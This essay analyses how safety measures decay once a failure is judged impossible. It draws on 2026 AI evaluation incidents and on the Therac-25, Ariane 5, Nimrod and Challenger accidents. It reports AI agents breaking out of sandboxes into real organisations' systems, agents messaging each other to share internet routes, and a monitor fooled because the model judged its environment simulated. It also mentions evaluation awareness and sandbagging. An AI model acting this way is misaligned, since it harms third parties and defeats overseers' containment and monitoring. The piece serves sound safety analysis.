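# How safety measures decay once a failure is treated as impossible

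## Impossibility claims and the safety measures that depend on them

In 2026 the AI developer Anthropic tested how well several of its Claude models could break into computer systems. The test instructions stated that the models had no internet access. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the models did have access, and three of them got into the real systems of three organisations before anyone at Anthropic or the firm supplying the test environment knew the connection was open.

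An impossibility claim is a statement that a given failure cannot happen, or is so unlikely that planners can leave it out. "The model has no internet access" is one example. Developers need such claims because nobody can guard against everything. But someone who is sure that a failure cannot occur will see no use for a measure that would catch it, and may remove the measure, never build it, or ignore its alarms. If the claim turns out to be false, little is left to catch the failure.

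### Agents, sandboxes and evaluations

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent as a system that carries out complex tasks with little or no human oversight, for example by creating files, taking actions on the web or handing work to other agents. These actions can do damage while people are still finding out what the agent is capable of, so developers usually test agents in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to isolate whatever runs in it from other systems.

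The report's glossary describes sandboxing in fairly modest terms, as restricting a system's ability to affect the outside world directly, which makes the system easier to oversee and control. How tight the restriction is depends on the job. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) describes a research environment in which some workloads were to run with no internet or tool access, while others needed limited browsing or a way to install software. (In the July 2026 incident, OpenAI models under test got out of that environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.) "Sandbox" covers all of these arrangements, and so does "containment", the general term for the barriers that keep a model's actions inside an intended boundary.

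An evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do. Many evaluations take place before release, and developers use the results to decide which safeguards the model needs. In a typical cybersecurity evaluation, the agent must break into another machine on a network and retrieve a hidden piece of text.

Evaluators often switch safeguards off for these tests. A released model usually comes with training that makes it refuse harmful requests, and with classifiers, which are separate programs that block prohibited inputs and outputs. Both would distort the measurement, because a model that refuses to attack a machine gets the same score as one that does not know how. In the tests described above, Anthropic ran its models without the usual classifiers and misuse monitoring but left their safety training in place. Other tests use "helpful-only" models, which lack the refusals too. *The 2026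 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) explains that the worst behaviour a test finds is only a lower bound on the worst the model could do, so tests tend to underestimate the danger. Evaluators remove refusals to reduce that underestimate.

Because these safeguards are missing, containment has to prevent the harm they would have prevented. Anthropic wrote that testing in this way is "safe only if the evaluation is appropriately contained".

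A classifier that blocks an attack changes an evaluation's result, but a monitor that watches the run and calls a human when the agent touches an outside network mostly does not. After the incidents, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) asked outside testers to monitor the model's thinking, actions and network activity continuously, and to end the run if the model goes out of bounds. The wish to measure full ability therefore does not explain why an evaluation lacks such a monitor. A belief that the environment was sealed might explain it, and so might cost or haste.

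Monitoring here means watching a model's actions, reasoning or network traffic, either live or afterwards. One form, chain-of-thought monitoring, is the automated reading of the reasoning a model writes before it acts. Another, retrospective review, is a search of stored logs or transcripts for failures nobody noticed at the time. Anthropic found its three incidents through such a review, about three months after the earliest one.

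Developers can make a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. A claim in that argument is load-bearing if the conclusion would fail were the claim false. A defeater is a specific reason why a claim might be false or its evidence might not support it. In Anthropic's tests, "no internet access" was a load-bearing claim, and a misconfigured machine was the defeater. The standard remedy is defence in depth, which uses several independent barriers so that the failure of one does not mean the failure of all. With enough barriers, the conclusion does not depend entirely on a claim about any one of them.

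### Three grounds for saying that it cannot happen

People who agree that a failure is impossible may agree for quite different reasons, and what would prove them wrong differs as well.

One reason to call a failure impossible is that the environment prevents it, whatever the model tries. For example, the network may have no route to the internet, or the machine may hold no passwords worth stealing. Engineers can check this kind of claim by inspection, so it is the most solid of the three when someone has actually checked it. It can still be wrong because a barrier that everyone assumes is there is missing, as in Anthropic's tests, or because the model gets through the barrier, as happened at OpenAI, where the models exploited a previously unknown flaw. The OpenAI case shows the risk of relying on the environment alone, since a sandbox is only known to hold against models of a certain skill.

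The claim can also mislead the model under test. Anthropic now advises testers to state limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as claims ("You do not have internet access"). If someone has left a connection open, the instruction still makes sense, but the claim is false and may lead the model to mistake real systems for simulated ones.

A second reason for treating a failure as impossible is that the model lacks the skill to cause it. On this view, the model could do no harm even if nothing restricted it. This is called an inability argument, and its evidence comes from evaluations that the model fails. But failing a test is weak evidence of being unable. Bengio and colleagues conclude in the Singapore Consensus that current tests cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability. Abilities are broad and depend on context, results can change substantially with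 the tools and set-up that testers supply, and people often discover unexpected abilities only after release. Some models also recognise that they are being tested and behave differently. Claude 4.6 did this so often that the testing firm Apollo Research decided its evaluations could not give reliable evidence of the model's alignment, meaning its tendency to act as its developers intend. That finding concerned behaviour rather than skill, but the same awareness would let a model underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Several developers already report that their evaluations no longer rule out a "high" level of risk from misuse in cybersecurity or biology, so they can no longer rely on the inability argument for those harms.

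The remaining reason is that the speaker considers the failure possible but too unlikely to plan for. Under the rules of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), designers of nuclear plants may treat a condition as "practically eliminated" if it is physically impossible, or if they can consider it "with a high level of confidence to be extremely unlikely to arise". *Non Paper Espoo Guidance* (2023), by Joint Project, a network of European non-governmental organisations and research institutes, quotes that wording and adds that a calculated probability below a general cut-off is not enough on its own to claim practical elimination.

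The IAEA's safety guide on the subject treats a nuclear plant's reactor core and its spent fuel pool differently. Designers must plan for the core melting and build features to cope with it, even though other requirements already make core damage very improbable. For the pool, where spent fuel is stored under water, the rules require a design that practically eliminates the uncovering of the fuel and the large release that could follow. The guide therefore doesn't include severe fuel damage in the pool among the melting accidents that designers must prepare to contain. A low probability alone doesn't excuse designers from building the next barrier, but a demonstration of practical elimination can, and safety then depends heavily on that demonstration being correct.

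"Negligible" also needs a denominator. Suppose that an agent has a 1 in 100,000 chance of getting out of its sandbox in any one run. Over 100,000 independent runs, the chance of at least one escape is

$$1-\left(1-\frac{1}{100{,}000}\right)^{100{,}000}\approx 0.63.$$

Cybersecurity evaluations run many thousands of times, as Anthropic points out, and they favour persistence and creativity in getting round obstacles. The assumption of independence can also fail. In OpenAI's case, the agents found a way to leave one another messages, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that they used it to share ways of reaching the internet. One agent's success then raises the odds for the rest, so multiplying separate small chances no longer gives the right probability.

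### Why an acceptable risk is a different matter

All three grounds concern what will or will not happen, whereas "the risk is acceptable" is a decision about what to put up with. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines risk as the combination of a harm's probability and severity, and risk tolerance as the level of risk that a person or organisation is willing to take on. Two people can agree on the probability and severity and still disagree about whether the risk is acceptable.

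People who accept a risk concede that the failure can occur, so they still have a reason to monitor for it, if only to learn whether their estimate was right. They lose that reason if they declare the failure impossible. In August 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported an incident in which it had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access and the model took a series of unauthorised actions online. Something went wrong there, as it did in Anthropic's tests, but in the institute's case nobody involved could have thought that the model was offline.

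In practice, people mix the judgement that a risk is acceptable with the judgement that a failure is impossible. A manager may sign off a test as an acceptable risk because the network is closed, which assumes that nothing can cross its boundary. If that assumption is false, the manager has accepted a different and larger risk than the one recorded.

### Four forms of decay

Safety measures that depend on an impossibility claim can decay in four ways.

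Sometimes people remove an existing safety measure. The clearest example is switching off classifiers for an evaluation, which is fine as long as the containment holds. Problems arise when staff remove the measure every time but check the claim that justifies removing it only once or never.

Sometimes nobody builds the measure at all, which is harder to notice because there is no change to detect. Anthropic found after its incidents that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It lacked explicit boundaries in the prompt, a process for verifying that a sandbox was sealed, and monitoring that allowed intervention during a run. It watched some high-risk evaluations live, but mostly relied on automated reviews of a sample of transcripts afterwards. Outsiders are even less likely to spot such a gap. Among 30 agents already on the market, *The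 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) found documented sandboxing or similar isolation for only 9, and no disclosed internal safety results for 25. These figures measure disclosure, and some agents without documented isolation may well have a sandbox.

In other cases the measure raises an alarm and someone explains it away. At Anthropic, automated monitors flagged flawed training environments (the simulated tasks on which a model practises), but human reviewers in some cases dismissed the flags as false positives, so the environments stayed in use longer than they should have. At OpenAI, a monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27, 2026, about two weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face. Staff traced the activity to agents in an evaluation and decided that the evaluation did not need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They had identified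 the source correctly, but that did not establish that it was safe to let the activity continue. Reviewers have to dismiss some alarms to get any work done, and a dismissal does not prove that anyone thought the failure impossible. Bengio and colleagues raise the possibility that an organisation may also play down a worrying finding because it has other priorities.

In the last form, a measure rests on a judgement that was reasonable when someone made it, but nobody revisits it. It involves no removal, gap or alarm. According to OpenAI's technical report, for example, the company's network controls balanced security against usefulness based on its "understanding of the threat at the time". Such judgements go out of date, but usually nobody has recorded when that will happen.

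Some safety measures decay as exceptions and shortcuts accumulate. A measure can also become inadequate without changing, because the models become more capable. Ajeya Cotra of METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, said in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* that developers can harden their sandboxes, but "your agents are going to be much more capable in six months". Cotra called an exclusive focus on securing test environments a "losing battle".

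A safety measure can also fail to keep up with volume. By spring 2026 Anthropic was producing training environments faster than its review system could vet them, even though it had improved that system with each generation of models. It froze changes for about a month and found some kind of problem in more than 10% of the environments in use. In April its security team concluded that the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences, and Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. This was a real attempt to revisit old judgements, months before the incidents came to light, but Anthropic says it overlooked evaluations, especially those that other organisations ran.

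## Why a probability of zero removes the case for monitoring

If a failure cannot happen, a monitor that watches for it has a cost and no benefit, so refusing to pay for one is the right decision. A careful team can reach that decision without any negligence. The assumption that the probability is zero therefore needs checking.

### When a monitor is worth its cost

Let *p* be the chance of the failure, *d* the chance that the monitor catches it in time, *L* the loss that a catch avoids, and *c* the monitor's cost. On average, the monitor pays for itself when

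$$p \times d \times L > c.$$

For example, if *L* is 1,000,000, *d* is 0.9 and *c* is 1,000, the break-even value of *p* is 1,000/900,000, or about 0.11%. A team that puts the chance of failure at 1% should buy the monitor, because the expected benefit is 9,000. At 0.01%, the expected benefit is only 90, and the team should spend its money elsewhere.

At *p* = 0 the left-hand side is zero whatever the other numbers are, so no monitor is ever worth having. The team at 0.01% would change its mind if the monitor became cheap enough, or if someone pointed out that the loss could be a hundred times larger, but a team at zero would have no reason to reconsider in either case.

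The chance and the cost must cover the same thing, whether that is one run or a year of testing. Anthropic's first review covered 141,006 evaluation runs in which a model could have reached the internet. Six of them led to the three break-ins, or about 1 in 23,500. With the invented loss above, a monitor would have been worth up to 38 per run, which sounds trivial, but comes to 5.4 million over all the runs. (Nobody knew the rate beforehand, and it needn't carry over to the next batch.)

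The inequality leaves out false alarms, which may cost more than the monitor itself. Stephenson (2025), in *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*, includes them in a model of weather warnings. The user pays *C* to take precautions after every warning, and loses *L* whenever the event arrives without one. If *s* is the share of occasions on which the event occurs, *H* the share of events that get a warning, and *F* the share of non-events that get one anyway, then warnings beat doing nothing only if

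$$\frac{H}{F} > \frac{C}{L-C}\times\frac{1-s}{s}.$$

The right-hand side grows without limit as *s* shrinks. Suppose that stopping and checking a run causes a loss of 100, an escape causes a loss of 1,000,000, and 1 run in 100,000 escapes. A monitor that catches 90% of escapes is then worth having if it raises false alarms on fewer than about 9% of the harmless runs. If only 1 run in 10 million escapes, the limit falls to about 0.09%. Rarity is therefore a good reason to reject a monitor that raises many false alarms. But Stephenson adds that someone who mainly fears a very large total loss should tolerate more false alarms than someone who wants the lowest average loss. In the paper's example, where a hazard occurs on one day in thirty, the best false alarm rate is 23% for the first person and 8% for the second.

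The starting probability also affects how people interpret an alarm. With 1 escape in 100,000 runs, a monitor that catches 90% of escapes and raises false alarms on 1% of other runs will be right about once in 1,100 alarms. A reviewer will find nothing nearly every time, but checking is still worthwhile because the average alarm represents an expected loss of about 900 and costs 100 to investigate. A reviewer who starts from zero must treat every alarm as false, because updating on evidence multiplies the starting probability by some factor, and zero times any factor is zero.

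### The chance that the argument is wrong

Nobody observes *p* directly. It comes out of an argument, and Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that such an argument gives only the probability of the disaster *if the argument is sound*. If *q* is the chance that the argument is flawed, *a* the chance of disaster when it is sound, and *b* the chance of disaster when it is flawed, then the full probability is

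$$p=(1-q)\,a+q\,b.$$

An impossibility claim sets the first term to zero but does not change the second. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the argument for a sealed sandbox has a flaw, and that a flawed sandbox has a 10% chance of letting a model out. Then *p* is at least 0.5%, and the monitor from the first example has an expected benefit of 4,500 and a cost of 1,000. The team would have to be about 98.9% sure of its argument to justify leaving the monitor out.

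Correcting for the chance that a report is flawed matters most when the probability it claims is smallest. If a report puts a catastrophe at one in a billion, and there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the report is flawed and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is, the overall probability is just over one in a million. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) gives a more extreme example from the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), a particle accelerator near Geneva. The physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a black hole disaster there. No human argument is that reliable, so his figure mostly describes the risk if the physics is right.

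The 5% chance of a flaw is a guess. The chance should be lower for a network that someone inspected this morning, and could easily be higher for one that everybody assumes somebody else has inspected. Ord and colleagues collected some rough evidence on how often careful people make mistakes, though none of it is about sandboxes. Journals in a large biomedical database retract about 6 papers in 100,000, but one statistical estimate puts the rate between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal were scrutinized as closely as the top ones. Hospital studies suggest a dosing error rate of about 1–2%.

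Ord and colleagues distinguish between flaws in an argument's theory, its model of the particular situation, and its calculations. In the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954, the designers understood the theory but left a contribution from lithium-7 out of their model, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. For a sandbox, these three parts roughly correspond to a belief that the isolation software works, a diagram of every route out, and the settings on the machines. At OpenAI the software had an unknown flaw, and at Anthropic the settings were wrong.

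A flawed argument can still have a true conclusion. One safety analysis for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory put the yearly risk of a particular doomsday scenario below 2 in a billion. The analysis had around 30 steps, and if each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of an error somewhere would be about 0.3%, far larger than the estimated risk. The collider had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a gap in the safety argument. Observers can only exist where their planet has survived, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Their corrected estimate was even lower, under one in a trillion per year. The formula therefore needs both the chance of a flaw and the chance of disaster given a flaw.

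Engineers sometimes assume that a system is certain to fail if their judgment of it is wrong. In *Confidence*, Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007) apply this assumption to an expert who has a doubt *x* that a system's failure probability is below *y*. The overall chance of failure is then at most *x* + *y* − *xy*. An expert who is 99.9% confident that a system is perfect can therefore claim only that the chance of failure is at most 1 in 1,000. To claim 1 in 100,000, the expert would need more than 99.999% confidence. Bloomfield and colleagues doubt that a real expert would ever express that much confidence, or that anyone would believe it. The assumption is deliberately pessimistic, and would turn a 5% doubt about the sandbox into a 5% risk of failure.

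AI safety cases can have the same weakness. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) examines an argument that an AI system poses no unacceptable cyber risk because it either lacks the ability to cause harm or has a control mechanism to stop it. The argument contains no probabilities, so the only doubt is whether its claims are true. The paper warns that confidence can fall toward zero when a realistic argument needs many independent claims to all be true. If there are twenty such claims and each is 95% certain, confidence in the whole argument is only 36%. Most false claims would not lead to disaster, but 5% is an optimistic estimate of the chance that a long argument contains a flaw.

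If an estimate of zero is wrong, it can only be too low, whereas a flawed argument for an ordinary estimate is often just as likely to have overstated the risk as understated it.

A better response to the doubt is to find a second argument that does not share the first one's weaknesses. The LHC's defenders did this when they argued that any black hole it produced would quickly decay; that even if one were stable, it would probably keep an electric charge, so cosmic rays would already have exposed the danger; and that the survival of dense stars rules out the remaining dangerous cases.

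Independence is hard to get, though. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state that they based their review for METR, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, solely on Anthropic's internal report. Outside reviewers who rely only on such a report can find bad reasoning, but they are unlikely to find an open network connection that the report's writers did not know about.

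### What silence shows

Months without an incident reassure people. How much they should depends on the chance that somebody would have noticed one.

Suppose that there is a 1% chance that a breach has occurred, and that the monitor raises no false alarms. If it would have caught a breach with probability *d* and has stayed silent, the remaining chance is

$$P(\text{breach}\mid\text{silence})=\frac{0.01\,(1-d)}{0.01\,(1-d)+0.99}.$$

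If the chance of a breach starts at 1% and a monitor that catches 90% of breaches finds nothing, the chance falls to about 0.1%. If staff instead read a random 5% of transcripts afterwards, and a breach would show up in only one transcript, finding nothing lowers the chance to about 0.95%. With no monitoring at all, it stays at 1%, however long you go without seeing a breach. *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence as a limit* describes the general pattern: as the chance of seeing the evidence falls toward zero, you learn less from its absence, and at zero you learn nothing.

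A team that considers escape impossible may not monitor for it, and then take the absence of alerts as evidence that it was right. The victims may not alert the team either. Anthropic's first disclosure involved three organisations. Anthropic managed to reach two of them, and neither had noticed the intrusions.

Even an active search can miss incidents. Anthropic later found that its first review had overlooked a set of transcripts with internet access, which contained a fourth incident, from January 2026. It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and had Claude review 9.2 million of them in a second stage. This search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity. The absence of new findings is stronger evidence than the earlier absence, because finding the known cases is at least a rough test of how many incidents the search catches. The test is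 limited, however, because it included only four cases and Anthropic already knew what they looked like.

The catch rate also depends on the kind of failure. Anthropic checked whether its new offline chain-of-thought monitors would have caught the three incidents it had studied in depth. They would have missed the Claude Mythos 5 incident, which Anthropic considered the most concerning, because the monitor concluded from the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated. The model's prompt had made the same false claim. Such a claim can therefore weaken the monitor meant to catch its consequences, and the monitor is less independent of the claim than it looks. Anthropic's new live monitors, which block actions, did reliably catch these behaviours.

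*CURA* (2026) reports similar unevenness for an alarm that watches agents operating a computer. The alarm caught 61% of failures on tasks that used several applications, 22% on browser tasks, and none on some others. It did well when an agent struggled for a long time without progress and badly when the failure was quick and looked normal. These were failures to complete a task, not escapes, but the lesson about silence still applies. If an escape alarm had the same catch rates, silence would reduce a 1% chance of a breach to about 0.4% on tasks that used several applications and 0.8% on browser tasks, a difference that a single average catch rate would hide.

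Silence is even weaker evidence that the failure is *impossible*. The sandbox in the earlier example had a 5% chance of resting on a flawed argument, and a 10% chance of an escape if the argument was flawed. After one silent period under a monitor that catches 90% of escapes, the chance of a flaw falls only to about 4.6%, because most flawed sandboxes would have had no escape in that period either. Many clean tests would be stronger evidence because, as Cook (2011) explains, the uncertainty around a zero result shrinks in proportion to the number of tests.

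### Which possibilities a team can dismiss

The correction above seems to require a monitor for every catastrophe someone can describe, because any argument that rules one out might be flawed, and nobody can monitor everything. Philosophers call the extreme version of this problem Pascal's mugging, in which someone names a disaster so large that even a minuscule probability of it appears to justify any precaution.

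Nobody can strictly prove that dropping a pencil will not destroy the world. Ord and colleagues argue that there is no plausible mechanism by which it would, so *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to be disastrous, and the two possibilities cancel out. The possibilities do not cancel out for a model tested near a network cable, because people know how it could get out, and keeping it in does not create an equal danger of the same kind. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) adds that the mugging objection hardly applies to AI, where the probabilities of disaster that people claim are far from tiny.

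A more practical complaint is that the 5% and the 10% are made up, and that anyone can justify a monitor by making up large enough numbers. This is a fair criticism of any single figure. *Big Bang, Low Bar* answers that risk managers often have to work with imprecise and contested probabilities, because doing nothing is also a choice. Zero is also a made-up number unless someone has checked the claim behind it. Still, a team that proposes a monitor should be able to say what the flaw might be and how it would lead to harm.

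The inequality also justifies leaving out a monitor in many cases. If a model could do at most 10,000 in damage, the expected benefit of a monitor in the flawed-sandbox example is 45, and a team can reasonably decline to spend 1,000 on it. A team can also pay for an independent inspection instead of buying the monitor. If the inspection cuts the chance of a flaw from 5% to 0.5%, then with the original loss of 1,000,000, the monitor's expected benefit falls from 4,500 to 450, which is below its cost. The team may then leave the monitor out for as long as the inspection's findings still apply to the machines it is using.

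## Earlier cases in medicine, spaceflight and aviation

Long before anyone tested AI agents, engineers left out safety measures because they were sure a failure would not happen. For four well-known accidents, investigators have worked out what people believed, which protection they went without, and what followed.

### Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a radiation therapy machine, made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), that treated tumours with either electrons or X-rays. X-ray treatment needed a beam current about 100 times stronger than electron treatment did, because a filter in the beam's path absorbed most of the beam. If the strong beam came on with the filter out of place, the patient would receive a massive overdose.

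AECL believed that testing had taken care of programming errors. Leveson and Turner (1993) report in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* that the company's 1983 safety analysis excluded any that remained. The analysis was a fault tree, a diagram that traces an accident back to the failures that could produce it. It gave a probability of 10⁻¹¹ that the computer would select the wrong energy and 4 × 10⁻⁹ that it would select the wrong mode, without justifying either number. Both apparently covered only hardware faults in the computer, though a reader could easily mistake them for the chance of a wrong selection from any cause.

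The previous model, the Therac-20, had independent protective circuits and mechanical interlocks, which keep the beam off when something is out of position. AECL chose not to duplicate all of them on the Therac-25 and relied on software instead. Trust in the software may not have been the only reason, as Leveson and Turner note that companies were also starting to think hardware backups weren't worth the expense.

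Between June 1985 and January 1987, the machine gave massive overdoses to six patients, three of whom died as a result. The first, in Marietta, Georgia, told the technician "You burned me", and the technician replied that this was impossible. The hospital's physicist later estimated that she had received one or two doses of 15,000 to 20,000 rads, compared with about 200 in a typical treatment. He asked AECL whether the machine could fire an electron beam without spreading it out, and its engineers said it could not.

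After the second overdose, in Hamilton, Ontario, AECL blamed a faulty switch, although it could not reproduce the fault. It changed the switch design and announced that the hazard rate had improved by "at least five orders of magnitude". The clinic's consultant and the Canadian regulator wanted an independent check on the position of the turntable carrying the filter, but AECL did not install one. When a hospital in Yakima, Washington, reported a third injury, AECL replied with two pages of technical reasons the machine could not have caused it. The hospital's physicist later wrote that the staff had believed AECL partly because of the claimed improvement of "five orders of magnitude".

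In March 1986, a patient in Tyler, Texas, received an overdose while the console showed that only 6 of the 202 requested units had been delivered. The radiation had saturated the dose sensors, which then gave a low reading. An AECL engineer reportedly said that the machine could not overdose a patient, and the company suggested an electrical problem. An independent firm found none, and the hospital put the machine back into use on April 7. Four days later, the machine fatally overdosed another patient. The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, and the machine's operator reproduced the error only after this second overdose.

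The Therac-20 contained the same programming error that had killed the patients in Tyler. A physicist at the University of Chicago had noticed that its fuses and breakers tripped, sometimes three times a week, whenever a new class of students started using it. He traced this to the error. The Therac-20 still had the hardware interlocks that the Therac-25 lacked, so the beam stayed off and nobody was hurt.

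Leveson explains in *Medical Devices* that there was never an official investigation of the Therac-25 accidents, so she and Turner worked from lawsuits and regulators' files. They blame overconfidence in the software, the removal of the interlocks, unrealistic risk assessments, poor software engineering and AECL's failure to follow up reports. They also warn against assuming that the latest repair has solved the problem. In September 1986, AECL told the US regulator that its corrections virtually eliminated the possibility of lethal doses like those in Tyler. The following January, before AECL had installed the corrections, a different software error gave a Yakima patient perhaps 8,000 to 10,000 rads instead of 86. An AECL manager said that the planned changes would have prevented this accident too. The final set of changes included a circuit that shuts off the beam independently of the software.

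### Ariane 5

In the Ariane 5 case, the claim that the failure was impossible had been true of an earlier rocket, Ariane 4. The two European launchers used nearly the same guidance unit. On Ariane 5, its software converted a number related to the rocket's horizontal velocity into a format that cannot hold anything above 32,767. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) describes how engineers looked for conversions that might overflow and found seven variables at risk. They protected four but left the other three unprotected because they reasoned that the values were physically limited or had a large margin of safety.

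On Ariane 4, horizontal velocity could safely go unprotected because the rocket's path kept it low for the first 40 seconds. Ariane 5 gained horizontal velocity five times faster. The board found no evidence that anyone had used trajectory data to check the unprotected variables, and the project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification. Protecting more variables would also have added to the computer's workload, which the engineers were trying to keep below 80%.

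The system had a backup unit, but it ran the same software. The specification required each unit to shut down if its software hit an error. This works well when a part breaks at random, because the other unit is probably still working, but a design error is present in both units.

Ariane 5 first flew on June 4, 1996. About 37 seconds after the engine ignition sequence began, the number overflowed and the backup unit shut down. The active unit shut down about 0.05 seconds later. The main computer read that unit's diagnostic data as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred, and the rocket broke up. The calculation that overflowed had no use after lift-off. Engineers had kept it from the earlier rockets, where it allowed a quick restart after a late hold in the countdown. They had used that feature once, in 1989.

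The board attributed the loss of the Ariane 5 to errors in specification and design that reviews and tests should have been able to catch. In 1992 the project had decided to leave the real guidance units out of its full flight simulations, partly because it considered them already fully qualified. The board accepted the technical arguments for leaving them out, but saw a definite risk in assuming that earlier use on Ariane 4 had validated the unit. A ground test with simulated Ariane 5 flight data would have exposed the fault.

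The source code gave no direct reason for leaving the three variables unprotected, and the volume of documentation unintentionally hid the assumption from outside reviewers. The board recommended that the programme identify every implicit assumption in its flight software and ask outsiders to judge the substance of the arguments, rather than confirm that someone had done the checks. It also wanted engineers to assume that software is faulty until the best available methods show otherwise, the opposite of the view it had found in the programme.

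### Nimrod XV230

*The Nimrod Review* (2009), an independent inquiry led by Charles Haddon-Cave, examined the loss of XV230, a British military patrol aircraft. According to the passages quoted in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, the people involved in the aircraft's safety case widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because the type had flown successfully for 30 years.

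The Nimrod safety case took nearly four years, from 2001 to 2005, and cost more than £400,000, according to the inquiry's finding quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. People who already assume an aircraft is safe have little reason to look hard for hazards, and the inquiry concluded that the task had become essentially a paperwork exercise. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, left 40% of the hazards open and 30% unclassified, according to the extract in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. George Baber, who led the Ministry of Defence's project team, told the inquest that the analysis had graded an explosion in the relevant compartment as "improbable". Army Technology reports his view that a higher grade would have warranted further action.

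On September 2, 2006, XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan after fuel leaked onto a hot pipe, and all 14 people on board died. In a speech, Haddon-Cave (2017) said that the crew had no chance of controlling the fire because they could not reach that part of the fuselage and no automatic system protected it. The safety case was an opportunity to notice this missing protection, though it cannot have caused the omission, since the aircraft was some 30 years old. The inquiry concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss.

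Budget cuts contributed to the Nimrod accident, alongside the assumption that the aircraft was safe. The Nimrod Review's *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)* describes a military logistics organisation that had to cut its costs by 20% in about five years while reorganising and supporting two wars. In 1998 a review team had warned that shrinking resources and rising demands threatened the fleet's airworthiness. Officials dismissed its concerns as "uninformed, crew-room level, emotive comment". In the following years nobody monitored trends in fuel leaks or analysed past failures of the hot-air ducts. Haddon-Cave judged the cuts and reorganisation a significant cause of the accident because they distracted the project team from safety. It is hard to tell how much the assumption contributed by itself, since the team's lack of time also made it convenient to believe the aircraft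 was safe.

### Challenger

NASA's managers put the chance of losing a space shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while its working engineers put it nearer 1 in 100. The physicist Richard Feynman calculated in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official inquiry's report, that if the managers were right, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

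The record of other rockets did not support the managers. A range safety officer counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets. Feynman thought that a failure rate of 1 in 50 was more reasonable for mature designs, and that special care might bring it below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000. NASA officials objected that these rockets had carried no crew. They wrote that because the shuttle did, its probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether they meant that it was close to 1 or that it should be.

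The shuttle's own record could not settle the matter. Challenger's last mission was the 25th of the programme. If the true risk was 1 in 100, the chance of 24 flights in a row without a loss was

$$0.99^{24}\approx 0.79,$$

and if it was 1 in 100,000, the chance was almost 1. The successes therefore favoured the managers' figure over the engineers' by a factor of only about 1.3. A single loss favours the engineers' figure by a factor of 1,000.

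Officials also claimed "a safety factor of three" for the O-rings, the rubber seals in the joints of the solid-fuel boosters. On some flights hot gas had eroded the rings or blown past them. The claim rested on a test in which a ring failed only when the cut in it was as deep as the ring's radius. Erosion on an earlier flight had reached a third of that depth. Feynman replied that if a bridge's beam cracks a third of the way through under the expected load, the bridge has no safety factor, because its designers did not intend the beam to crack. NASA also had a mathematical model of the erosion, but it was a curve fitted to scattered data. Some points lay at twice the predicted value, so erosion twice as deep as predicted would not have been surprising.

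Managers gave up the rule that unexplained damage should stop flights. NASA imposed a formal launch constraint because of O-ring damage, but the booster project's manager waived it for each flight that followed. On January 28, 1986, a seal failed in the right-hand booster, and Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch, killing its crew of seven.

The official inquiry, the Rogers Commission, blamed the seal for the accident and named the flawed decision to launch as a contributing cause. In a chapter called "An Accident Rooted in History", it traced the decision back through years of earlier flights. It also asked, in "The Silent Safety Program", why NASA's safety staff had played so little part.

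### Normalization of deviance

The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the same records for *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) and described a pattern she called the normalization of deviance. In her account, NASA and its contractor repeated a cycle with the O-rings many times. A shuttle returned with damage that the design did not allow for. Engineers reported it and officially recognised the increased risk, then reviewed the evidence and found an explanation under which the damage was tolerable. Managers accepted the risk on that basis, and the shuttle flew again.

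If the flight succeeds, the success becomes evidence in the next review. People also come to expect the damage they have just accepted, so they ask whether the new damage is worse than last time. After a few rounds, hardly anyone asks the original question of why there was any damage at all. Each step can look small and well documented.

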